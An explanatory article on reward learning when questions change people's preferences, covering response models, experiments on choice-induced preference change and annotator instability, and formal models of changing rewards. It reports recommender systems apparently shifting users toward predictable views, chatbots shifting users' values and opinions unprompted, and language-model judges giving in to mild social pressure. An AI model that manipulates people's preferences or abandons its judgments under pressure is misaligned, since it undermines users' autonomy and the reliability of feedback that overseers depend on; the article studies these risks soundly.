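# Reward learning when asking people about their preferences changes those preferences

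## How reward learning works, and what it assumes about preferences

Reward learning is a group of machine-learning methods where a system, called the learner, infers what a person wants from their answers or behaviour and uses the result to decide what to do. Engineers turned to it because goals are hard to write down. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that even machine-learning specialists struggle to write an objective that produces two-legged walking, although they can walk themselves. The learner therefore infers a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number to represent the person's preferences. It can draw on demonstrations or corrections, but much recent work relies on queries, which are questions or comparisons that the learner puts to a person.

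Nearly all of this work treats a query as a measurement of a preference that already exists and that the question does not change. People's preferences are often less fixed than this. A question can start someone thinking, and they may want something else afterwards. A smaller body of formal work accounts for this possibility by changing one specific part of the standard method.

### One question and one update

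Suppose an assistant plans weekends for Ruth. It shows her two plans, a quiet cabin in the hills (A) and a lively trip to the city (B), and asks which she prefers. For simplicity, the assistant considers only two hypotheses: the cabin is worth either one unit more to Ruth than the city, or one unit less. It initially gives each hypothesis a 50% probability. Ruth then picks the cabin.

How far the assistant's belief should move depends on how reliably Ruth's answers track her preferences. That link is the response model. If the learner assumed that people never err, it would draw silly conclusions. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives the case of a chess player who blunders into a forced loss: a machine that took the player for perfectly rational would infer that the player wanted to lose. The usual response model therefore allows for mistakes, and makes them rarer as the stakes grow:

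$$P(\text{Ruth picks } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Here $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the rewards of the two plans, and the formula is the logistic function of the reward difference. $\beta$ sets how consistent the person is. At zero she answers at random, and when $\beta$ is large she picks the better plan almost every time. With $\beta = 1$, a person who values the plans equally picks A half the time, one who values A by one unit more picks it 73% of the time, and one who values it by three units more picks it 95% of the time. Because the formula depends only on the difference, Ruth's answers don't show whether she likes both plans or dreads both.

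Ruth's answer had a probability of 73% under the cabin hypothesis and 27% under the city hypothesis, so by Bayes' rule the assistant's belief in the cabin hypothesis rises from 50% to 73%. If Ruth picks the quiet plan again from a similar pair, it rises to 88%.

Real systems describe each option by a list of features (price, noise, hours of travel) and learn a weight for each feature, so Ruth's answer about one pair of plans helps predict her preferences among plans she has never seen. The system updates its beliefs in the same way, but over all possible weights instead of two hypotheses.

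A person's mistakes help show how strongly she prefers one option to another. If she never erred, she would pick the cabin every time whether she preferred it slightly or enormously, so her answers would show only which plan she prefers. If she occasionally picks the city, her answers show that the gap is small. Barnett and colleagues build on this and find that asking the less consistent of two people is often more informative. Inferring the strength of preferences from inconsistent answers causes problems, however, when the preferences themselves change.

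Specialists call this response model Boltzmann rationality, or the Bradley-Terry model. It is the most common in the field, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls it "clearly wrong". People's errors are systematic, whereas the model treats them as random variation around a settled preference. People click on headlines and later regret it, prefer flattering answers from chatbots, and answer without knowing all the relevant facts. A learner that uses the model includes the effects of these errors in its estimate of what the person wants.

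### Choosing what to ask next

People tire of questions, so a learner has to choose them well. Researchers use two main criteria.

Under expected information, the learner asks the query it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, measure this uncertainty as entropy, in bits. For each candidate query, the learner works out what it would believe after each possible answer, then averages the remaining uncertainty, weighted by how likely each answer is. A choice between two equally quiet cabins would teach Ruth's assistant nothing about whether she prefers quiet or lively places, since both hypotheses predict the same answer. Pallone and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about noise, choosing the best single query each time is also the best way to reduce entropy over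 a whole series.

The alternative is to value a query by how much it should improve the learner's later decisions. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, use this criterion for robots that ask for help while they work. The robot estimates how well it would do acting on its current belief, and how well it would do on average across the possible answers to its query. It asks only when the expected gain passes a set threshold. In their driving simulator, the car has to learn preferences such as the person's preferred lane, speed range and following distance. If the same manoeuvre is best under every plausible set of preferences, an answer cannot improve the car's next move, so the car has no reason to ask, although a learner that valued queries only for their information might still do so.

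Both calculations treat the query only as evidence. Neither includes a term for how the question affects Ruth, so neither can distinguish a question that reveals her taste from one that changes it. A learner that acts on her answers may even benefit from changing her taste.

### Where the static-preference assumption enters

After $n$ answers $I_1, \dots, I_n$, the learner's belief about the person's weights $w$ is

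$$P(w \mid I_1, \dots, I_n) \;\propto\; P(w)\,\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(I_j \mid w)$$

In words, the formula multiplies the starting belief in each possible $w$ by the probability that $w$ gives to each answer so far. It uses the same $w$ throughout, with no separate $w_1$ for the person who answered the first question and $w_n$ for the person who answered the last. This is the static-preference assumption, that a person's reward function stays the same while the system learns and acts. Carroll and colleagues consider it unrealistic, and remark that hardly anyone would expect the same result from running reward learning on the same person twice, 80 years apart.

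Barnett and colleagues prove that, with enough random queries to people who fit the logistic model, the learner's belief converges to the true weights. The theorem assumes that there is a single set of true weights.

Suppose Ruth's tastes change, so that she chooses the quiet plan ten times in spring and the lively plan ten times in autumn. Under the formula above, the answers cancel, and the assistant is back at 50% for each of its two hypotheses. If it also considers a third hypothesis, that Ruth is indifferent, her twenty answers are about eleven times more probable under that hypothesis than under either of the others. The assistant will conclude that she hardly cares, although she had a definite view in each season. It makes this mistake because it treats the change in her preferences as noise, and treats noise as a sign that she values the two plans almost equally.

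Assuming that preferences stay fixed does little harm over short periods. Myers and colleagues give users' changing preferences as one reason for robots to ask questions while they work, but still treat the preference as fixed within a single run. That seems fair for one drive on a motorway, but it is harder to defend for an assistant that talks to someone daily for years.

Why preferences change matters more than how fast they change. If Ruth's tastes drift because she is getting older, the assistant could account for much of the drift by giving her old answers less weight. But if the assistant's questions change her tastes, asking more questions will change them further, and no number of answers will reveal what she wanted before the first question.

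### Revealing, nudging, shifting and informing

When Ruth's answer differs from the one she would have given yesterday, there could be several reasons. The standard method is designed entirely for the simplest one, which is that the question revealed a preference she already had and yesterday's answer would have been a mistake.

A response effect is a change in the answer caused by how the question is put, without a change in the preference. The assistant asks Ruth whether she would like the peaceful cabin or yet another crowded weekend, and she says the cabin. She would have said the city if asked in neutral words, and she would book the city if she were booking for herself. The model in Pallone and colleagues can represent some response effects because it has a noise channel between the "true response", which follows from the person's preferences and the options on offer, and the answer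 that the learner observes. The channel can represent a steady bias, such as a habit of picking whichever option comes first. It cannot represent an earlier question affecting a later answer, because the model assumes that the noise does not depend on what came before.

An induced preference shift is a change in the preference itself, caused by the system's questions or actions. After a month of being asked to picture quiet mornings, Ruth has come to want them. She picks the cabin however the assistant words the question, and she books cabins even when nobody has asked her anything. A better model of the noise in her answers would not help, because her answers accurately report a preference that the assistant helped to create.

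An induced shift is easy to confuse with discovery, in which the person learns a fact and so finds out what she already wanted. Suppose the assistant mentions that the city hotel is next to a building site, and Ruth switches to the cabin. Her answer has changed and will stay changed, as in an induced shift. But she wanted to sleep well all along, and only her belief about which plan would let her do that has changed.

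Current methods mostly cannot distinguish beliefs from preferences. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function at a given moment as whatever the best available reward-learning technique would output about the person then, and existing techniques pick up beliefs and moods along with preferences. The researchers find it strange to count a pure change of belief as a change of reward, just as it would be odd to say that someone's values have changed because she no longer wants breakfast after eating it. But they do not draw a line between belief and preference, because any such line takes a stance on what should count as the person's real wants, and they doubt that a learner could separate all these factors in practice.

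It is still worth distinguishing discovery from induced shifts, because mistakes in either direction do harm. Designers who count discovery as an induced shift will penalize a system for telling Ruth about the building site, while counting induced shifts as discovery would let them excuse any manipulation by saying she merely found out what she really liked. A system can also do wrong by changing only beliefs. If the assistant had invented the building site, it would have deceived Ruth even though her preference for sleep stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues suggest that one could judge outcomes by how the person would evaluate them with correct beliefs. This deals with the lie, but someone has to say which beliefs are correct.

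Some cases fit none of these descriptions well. Someone who has never thought about quiet or lively weekends may have no preference for a question to reveal, and when they answer, an observer can hardly tell whether they found a preference or formed one.

### Where the worry came from

Economists have long studied tastes that change with experience; C. C. von Weizsäcker published notes on them in 1971. In AI, the best-known statement of the worry comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He was writing about the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Companies usually design these to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. Russell argued that a better way to do this than showing items the user likes is to "change the user's preferences so that they become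 more predictable". *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021) quotes the passage at length. People with extreme political views are easier to predict, Russell argued, so the algorithm gets more clicks by moving users toward such views. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

When a recommender shows a user a page of items and the user picks one, the page works much like a query. The choice gives the system evidence about the user's tastes, and seeing the page may change those tastes.

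zdgroff, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described and doubted that existing ones did. Making people more predictable is hard. Whatever an algorithm gained by it would, on this view, disappear beside the gain from simply showing people what they already click on. zdgroff also insisted on the difference between information and preference. A user who meets a new YouTube channel becomes more likely to click on its next video, and nobody needs to have changed what the user wants. One reply called that line thin, and asked on which side of it a disagreement about abortion would fall.

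Another commenter raised an objection that seems more damaging. Extreme content attracts clicks immediately, so an algorithm optimized only for immediate clicks would show plenty of it, and some users would become more extreme as a result. The feed would look the same as under Russell's explanation. Radicalized users may therefore be good evidence that the program changes people, but they are poor evidence that training has favoured it *because* it makes people predictable.

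In a more cautious 2022 essay, Russell raises the possibility that a machine may gradually mould a person's preferences "in directions that make them easier to satisfy", and compares this with what culture and propaganda already do. Preferences can be predictable without being easy to satisfy. A user who reliably clicks on things that enrage her, for example, is predictable but far from satisfied. Later formal work mostly studies the case where preferences become easier to satisfy. Russell also resists the idea that preferences should simply stay fixed. Newborn infants lack the preferences of adults, so people must acquire them somehow, and a machine meant to help a person over many years has to serve the preferences she has at one time or another, or some average of them.

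Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that nobody had yet measured the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice. They added that companies' own figures would not show it, because the standard measures count engagement, not changes in preference. A system that completely overwrote a user's tastes would still score well if the user kept clicking.

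## Evidence that asking changes answers and preferences

Unlike a company's engagement figures, an experiment can show whether asking people a question changes their answers or preferences. A researcher puts a question to one group, leaves a similar group alone, and later compares the two. If the later measurement happens in the same setting as the question, any difference may be only a response effect. Evidence of an induced preference shift has to come from a different setting, such as a choice the person later makes for her own reasons, without being asked. Psychologists have sometimes collected such evidence, but researchers who study feedback for AI systems rarely have.

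### Does choosing something make people like it more?

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate a set of items, choose between two of them, and then rate the items again. Reward learning systems use the same kind of choice as a query. The second time, people tended to rate the item they had chosen higher than before and the item they had rejected lower. Psychologists call this widening gap the spreading of alternatives. Most took it as evidence that choosing changes preferences, and explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes and actions conflict. Someone who has rejected an attractive item can ease the discomfort by deciding that it was less attractive than they had thought.

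In 2010, Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that the experiment would give the same result with people whose preferences never moved. Suppose Ruth rates both the cabin and the city trip 7 out of 10, but has always liked the cabin slightly more. Her first ratings missed the difference because ratings are imprecise. When she has to choose, she will probably pick the cabin, and when she rates the plans again, the cabin will probably come out ahead. Her ratings have spread, but her tastes are the same. If $u$ is her fixed liking for each plan, and her second ratings are right on average, then for two plans with equal first ratings

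$$E[\text{spread}] = E[u_{\text{chosen}} - u_{\text{rejected}}]$$

This is positive as long as people tend to choose what they like more.

A control group that rates twice without choosing does not solve the problem. Researchers who used one normally excluded participants who chose the item they had rated lower, about a quarter of the total. They could not exclude similar people from the control group, because that group made no choices. Chen and Risen also ran two experiments in which the spreading appeared before participants chose, so the choice could not have caused it.

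Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's general proof contains an error. A restricted version of the proof still holds, and the practical problem remains. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment 10,000 times with artificial participants whose preferences stayed fixed. The ratings still spread, and they spread more after hard choices than after easy ones, as dissonance theory predicts.

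Later researchers redesigned the experiment so that the choice would carry no information about existing tastes. In a "blind" choice, described in *When Flexibility Is Stable*, participants falsely believe that they are choosing between two items, so the outcome cannot reflect what they already liked. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies, with 2,191 participants, that avoided the flaw by various methods. The average effect was $d = 0.40$ (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no sign that publication bias explained it. ($d$ gives the size of an effect in standard deviations. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.) However, *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* disputes the usual reading of some of this research and reports finding no such change in an experiment where participants explicitly compared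 the items.

On balance, choosing seems to change later ratings, but higher ratings need not mean a stronger preference, because people may adjust their second rating simply to look consistent. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, a news report, describes a study in which people chose between similar holiday destinations and rated them again, both straight away and three years later. After three years, they still rated the destinations they had chosen more highly, but not if a computer had told them what to choose. It seems unlikely that people were still trying to look consistent with an answer they had given three years before.

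This is probably the best evidence from psychology that something like a query can change a person's preferences. The change is modest and favors whatever the person answered, so asking Ruth again would confirm the learner's first estimate. Even here, it is hard to rule out that people are discovering their preferences rather than changing them. Some neuroimaging results suggest that the change happens during the decision, not afterwards, perhaps because comparing two options draws attention to features the person had not considered.

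### Asking people what they intend to do

Another line of research measures behaviour instead of ratings. Researchers ask people whether they intend to exercise, give blood or attend a health check, then compare how often they do it with the rate among people who never answered the question. Psychologists call the difference the question-behaviour effect.

Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests and found a small positive effect, $d = 0.24$. It was larger for socially desirable behaviours, for easy ones, and among students. The student difference matters for generalizing the result, and *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, an updated meta-analysis of health studies, also found it, with effects of 0.14 for students and 0.05 for everyone else. The estimate for non-students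 is precise, because it comes from about 69,000 people, but close to zero. For blood donation, the estimate from about 14,000 people was also 0.05, with a confidence interval that just touched zero. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary on Wood and colleagues' review, noted that their own review had reached a different conclusion, and judged the case for using such questions in public health "currently limited".

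Some individual studies found lasting effects. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors*, a report on a later trial, cites two of them. In one, students who had answered questions about exercise reported 12% more of it two months later. In the other, questions about drinking reduced alcohol consumption by 18% after twelve months. The exercise figure is self-reported, and people who have told a researcher that they intend to exercise may later exaggerate how much they did, which would be a response effect in the follow-up survey.

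When researchers observe the behaviour directly, a response effect cannot explain the difference, because there is no answer to distort. A question can slightly change what people do, but nobody has established that it does so by changing what they want. A person who already wanted to give blood may only have needed a reminder. Reminders would work best for behaviour that is easy and that people already approve of, which is roughly where Wood and colleagues found the larger effects. They also tested several proposed mechanisms, including cognitive dissonance and the idea that a question brings an existing attitude to mind more easily, and found little support for any of them.

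Either case is a problem for a learner that infers preferences from behaviour. If Ruth's assistant asks whether she plans to go hiking this month and then counts her hikes as independent evidence that she likes hiking, it will overestimate how much she would have hiked without the question.

### Ratings that pull other ratings

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. It matters for recommender systems because many of them show a predicted rating before the user gives one.

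Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, ran three laboratory experiments to test whether displayed ratings change people's own ratings. In two of them, participants saw a rating that supposedly came from a recommender but had been set by the researchers, then watched a television programme and rated it immediately afterwards. Their ratings moved toward the displayed one, even though they could judge the programme for themselves. The size of the effect depended on how reliable the system seemed. In the third experiment, participants rated jokes, and the researchers shifted the displayed predictions by varying amounts. Larger shifts in the predictions produced larger shifts in participants' ratings.

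Adomavicius and colleagues interpret this as an effect on preferences that people form as they answer. The experiments are also compatible with a pure response effect, in which two people enjoy a programme equally but the one who has just seen a 4.5 on the screen rates it higher. Distinguishing these explanations would require another measure, such as whether people shown a high number go on to watch more of the series. Under both explanations, training on the ratings is a problem because the learner will partly be learning from its own predictions.

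### Annotators who do not notice a swapped choice

Human feedback is central to training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Several recent experiments examine how stable the annotators' choices are.

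*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) uses a method from research on choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice that someone has replaced their choice with another. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for choices they had not made.

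Wu recruited 50 annotators online, and each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After half of the choices, annotators saw the response they had selected on a new page and were asked to justify their choice. For each annotator, four of these pages instead showed the rejected response, under a heading that identified it as the one they had selected as better. Annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One annotator had chosen an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star. When shown the rejected response, which described Lucifer as a planet, the annotator praised it as "specific and accurate".

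That annotator was not typical, since only 21% of the justifications drew on the content of the swapped response. About 35% described the response the annotator had originally chosen, even though it was no longer on the screen. Most of the rest were too vague to match to either response, such as "Good response. I like it". Failing to notice a swap therefore doesn't mean that the annotator came to prefer the other response. Many of these annotators seem to have kept their original opinion and not read the page closely.

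Wu argues that choice blindness also changes preferences, but the support for this comes from earlier work, in which people's altered choices between faces carried over into later choices and reversed political answers shifted voting intentions. Wu's annotation experiment did not test for such later effects. It shows that annotators often don't hold their choices firmly enough to defend them. It does not show that 91% of labels, or any other share, are wrong, because RLHF platforms record the annotator's first click, and Wu's annotators made that click before any swap took place.

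Using language models as judges instead of people may not avoid the problem. Wu gave the same kind of task to fifteen models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, then calmly told each one that it had preferred the opposite response. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. The models could still see their earlier answer and reasoning, which made the task fairly easy. When Wu had them first give only a choice, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, including from 1.5% to 51.7% in DeepSeek-R1, while six still caught nearly every false attribution. Mild social pressure had a much stronger effect. When a user correctly stated the model's choice but suggested that it reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time. These results aren't evidence about human preferences, but they weaken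 the case for replacing human annotators with these models.

In a third experiment, Wu measured how much wrong labels harm reward models. He trained two, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on a public set of about 160,000 comparisons after randomly reversing some of the labels. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average gap between the smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected responses. Halving the gap in the larger model required reversing 32.6%. Accuracy, meaning how often the model ranked the preferred response higher, fell much less. With 10% of the labels reversed, it dropped by under one percentage point in the smaller model.

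The logistic response model explains why these two measures diverge. A preference of three units normally produces 95% agreement. If 16.3% of the labels flip at random, agreement falls to about 80%, and the learner infers a preference of only 1.4 units. It still ranks the options correctly, and accuracy depends only on the ranking, so developers who monitor accuracy would see little sign of the error.

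The reversals did more harm when Wu concentrated them on close comparisons. Reversing 30% of the labels nearly destroyed the signal when Wu chose the closest pairs, but left it largely intact when Wu chose the clearest ones. If people's choices are least stable when they barely prefer one option to the other, random reversals will understate the damage. Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. With half of the labels reversed, the selected responses were no better than random ones, according to the model trained on clean labels. The damaged model's own scores for the selected responses still rose as it had more responses to choose from.

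These results show what would happen if a given share of labels were unreliable. A program reversed the labels, so the results cannot be used to estimate that share in practice.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Choice blindness raises the possibility that some annotators had no settled preference to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, using two ideas from the social sciences.

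A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when researchers asked people the same political questions at different times, many people's answers on some issues were barely related to their earlier ones. They seem to have answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The person does weigh real considerations, but might weigh others on another day. People sometimes choose A over B but rate B higher, and they choose differently between treatments depending on whether they hear about a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate.

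Ghafouri and colleagues used two existing datasets to check how consistently people rate similar material. In PRISM, where people rated responses from language models, they found 683 cases in which the same person had rated very similar material twice. In 20% of them, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, the figure was 36% of 673 pairs, but the researchers used a looser definition of similarity there, and some of the paired prompts did differ in how harmful they were. For pairs they judged equivalent in meaning, about 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

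The researchers then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They attributed 57% to non-attitudes and 32% to constructed preferences. In one non-attitude case, an annotator rated a routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a constructed case, the same neutral answer to whether Kanye is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one time and evasive at another.

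The percentages are shares of 44 cases that the researchers selected because the scores disagreed, so they don't show that 57% of all annotations reflect no attitude. The classification also rests largely on the researchers' judgement of whether the content gives anyone a reason to have a preference. Inattention could also explain the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, but a person can pass a check and stop paying attention later.

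In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators also rated prompts as about 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving them out changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased toward permissive judgements, whereas a standard response model assumes symmetrical noise. The shape of the scale may account for part of this, because someone who rates nearly every dangerous prompt close to 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

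If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, a reward learner can treat that as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they think it goes wrong for non-attitudes, because the learner would estimate the strength of a preference that does not exist. That seems right, and it also limits what a model of preference change can do. Repeated ratings show that answers are unstable, but not that the first question caused the second answer.

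### Value priorities before and after a conversation

An assistant also talks decisions through with people, which gives it many more chances to influence what they care about than asking them to compare options does. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured this influence in a preregistered experiment with 200 adults in the United States. Participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or read a fixed AI-generated text, with 50 people in each group.

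Each participant went through three rounds. In every round they read a real dilemma from someone seeking advice, wrote their own advice, and completed part of a standard values questionnaire by rating how similar they were to descriptions of people with various priorities. They talked with an AI model only in the second round, for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to act as a thinking partner and leave the recommendation to the participant, and the prompt did not mention any values.

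After the conversation, participants gave more weight to personal values, such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones, such as security and caring for others. Compared with the people who read the fixed text, the shift was $d = 0.51$ for ChatGPT, 0.46 for Claude and 0.37 for Gemini. Most of the shift came from valuing achievement and status more, and participants did not report caring much less about others. By the end of the third round, which had a new dilemma and no AI, the differences from the comparison group were close to zero. That round took about six minutes, and a typical session took under half an hour.

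This is more than the usual response effect, because everyone answered the same type of questionnaire with the same wording, and the conversation took place before it. But it is not a lasting preference shift. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the conversation temporarily made some values more prominent without changing the person's long-term priorities. A learner that asked its questions straight after a chat would still record the temporary priorities as the person's own. The effect would also matter to the person, who may make the actual decision before it fades.

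Both the shift and its disappearance have other possible explanations. People who talked to a model also spent about four minutes longer on that round, so extra reflection may explain some of the difference. The third round came later and also used a different dilemma, so the shift may have faded, or it may have lasted only for the problem that participants had discussed. With 50 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a small lasting effect.

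*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model can change people's opinions without being instructed to. 616 people in Britain gave their view on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some then spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own thoughts aloud. Even when the model had no assigned position, opinions moved in a pro-feminist direction. The researchers measured opinions again straight after the conversation, so the experiment cannot show how long the change lasted. Some of the change may also be discovery, since the model could have given people new information.

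### Changing people to fit the response model

Most researchers treat the influence of a question as a source of error, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) try to use it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, they suggest that if annotators do not answer as the response model assumes, designers can change how annotators answer instead of changing the model.

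Their experiments used a simple game in which a vehicle moves across a grid. In one version it loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 points for reaching the goal. Annotators saw two short paths and said which they preferred. The researchers considered two main ways in which people might judge a path. Partial return is the total score along the path itself. Regret is the amount by which the path's moves fall short of the best available ones:

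$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the best total score still achievable from the vehicle's position at step $t$, and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the best total still achievable if it makes the path's move at that step. Suppose the goal is ten moves away. One path makes three moves straight toward it, for a partial return of −3 and a regret of zero. The other makes three moves to collect a coin and ends up eleven moves from the goal. Its partial return is higher, at −2, but the best possible total is now 37 points instead of 40, so its regret is 3. If the learner assumes the annotator is comparing partial returns when they are comparing regret, or the reverse, it will misinterpret their answer.

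The researchers tried three ways to move annotators toward judging paths by a chosen standard, either partial return or regret. In the first, they displayed each path's value on that standard next to it, without telling people to use the number. In the second, they trained people to calculate the value, then tested them in the same game or a different one. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

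| Intervention | People per condition | Moved toward partial return? | Moved toward regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | Yes ($p < 0.01$) | Yes ($p < 0.01$) |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes ($p < 0.01$) | Yes ($p < 0.01$) |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Yes ($p < 0.01$) | No difference |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes ($p < 0.05$) | Not significant |
| Rewording, game with random events | 10 | Not tested | Not significant |

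The training failed to move people toward regret in the new game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that participants were tired from learning a difficult calculation. The control group was also already fairly close to the regret standard, which left less room for improvement. In the game with random events, the researchers tried another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", meant to draw attention to where a path was likely to lead. It moved answers significantly toward regret but not toward the standard they intended. Researchers therefore cannot be sure how a question will change answers, even when they design it to steer them.

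Answers that agreed more closely with the response model usually produced better reward functions, but not always. Annotators who had learned to judge by partial return in the same game gave answers that matched partial return more closely, but the reward functions inferred from those answers performed comparatively poorly.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people express preferences, not the underlying reward function. This is plausible in their experiments, mostly because of the design. The reward function was a game's points system, which the researchers taught to everyone before anyone compared paths, and participants had no reason to start valuing coins differently because of a question about them. The researchers did not need to show that people's own values survived the intervention, and they did not test this.

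The claim is close to true by definition when only the wording of the question changes. Which path has better immediate outcomes and which path someone prefers are different questions, and she can answer both honestly without changing her mind. The training results are harder to reconcile with the claim, because people who had learned to judge by partial return went on to do so in a new game with different rewards. They may simply have been following the instructions from the first game, but outside a game it is much harder to separate how someone evaluates options from what she values. If an assistant spent a month training Ruth to judge weekends by how much she enjoyed each hour, she might well begin to care less about how rested she felt on Monday.

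A direct test would apply the same interventions to people's own preferences, such as those about holidays or news. It would then remove the displayed numbers and special wording and observe what people chose for themselves some weeks later. If the interventions changed only how people expressed their preferences, these choices should match those of a control group.

### How long does a shift last?

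Follow-up periods range from minutes to years, but the long ones mostly come from the studies least like reward learning. The three-year result concerns choices between holidays, and the twelve-month result concerns drinking after a health questionnaire. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values, which still had an effect after four weeks. They also cite an experiment in which five minutes with a chatbot set up to shift moral judgements changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. These results are compatible with Rahman and colleagues' own finding of an effect that disappeared quickly, because the studies involved different questions and outcomes and, in some cases, a deliberate attempt to persuade.

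None of the experiments on AI feedback followed annotators for even a day after the session. Wu did not test whether annotators who defended a swapped response would later choose it, and notes that the experiment cannot show how preferences drift when people repeatedly use models that learn from them. The PRISM ratings include repeated answers but no comparison group that skipped the first question.

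Persistence matters so much because a learner asks more than once. Suppose each daily question moves Ruth's preference by an amount $d$ in the same direction, and a fraction $k$ of any earlier movement survives until the next day. After many days, her preference just after a question will have moved by

$$d + kd + k^2 d + \dots = \frac{d}{1-k}$$

If half of the movement fades each day, the total never exceeds $2d$, and a designer could reasonably ignore it when $d$ is small. If only 1% fades each day, the total approaches $100d$. An experiment that measures people once, right after a single question, gives the same result in both cases. To estimate $k$, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different series of questions, stop asking, and then measure preferences several times. Each measurement would need different people, because measuring preferences also involves asking about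 them.

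## Formal models of preferences that change

The calculation with $d$ and $k$ treats Ruth's preference as a single number that every question shifts in the same direction. A system that also acts on her answers needs a fuller model. Its designers have to specify how questions and actions change her preferences, and which version of those preferences to use when judging the results.

### A decision model in which the person can change

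A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a system that repeatedly takes an action and moves to a new state of the world, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A reward function scores each step, and the system looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward.

Carroll and colleagues extend this to people whose preferences change. Their Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) has five parts:

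- $S$, the possible states of the outside world
- $\Theta$, the possible reward parameters $\theta$, each standing for one condition the person might be in
- $A$, the actions available to the system
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, the probability of each next state and next $\theta$, given the current ones and the action
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, a family of reward functions, one for each $\theta$

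In a DR-MDP, the cognitive state $\theta$ covers anything about the person that affects how she would rate a step, including her beliefs and emotions. Each step has one score for every value of $\theta$, so designers can ask how Ruth in autumn would rate a weekend she took in spring. An ordinary MDP is the special case with only one $\theta$, and so only one score per step.

A query fits this definition as an action. The assistant asks question $q$, Ruth's answer $y$ becomes part of the next state, and her $\theta$ may move to a new value $\theta'$:

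$$P(y, \theta' \mid \theta, q) = P(y \mid \theta, q)\;P(\theta' \mid \theta, q, y)$$

The first factor is the response model and the second is the preference dynamics. Standard reward learning has only the first, because it assumes that $\theta'$ always equals $\theta$.

With both factors, the learner updates its belief $b$ by weighing each $\theta$ by how well it predicted the answer, then allowing for movement:

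$$b'(\theta') \;\propto\; \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,P(y \mid \theta, q)\,P(\theta' \mid \theta, q, y)$$

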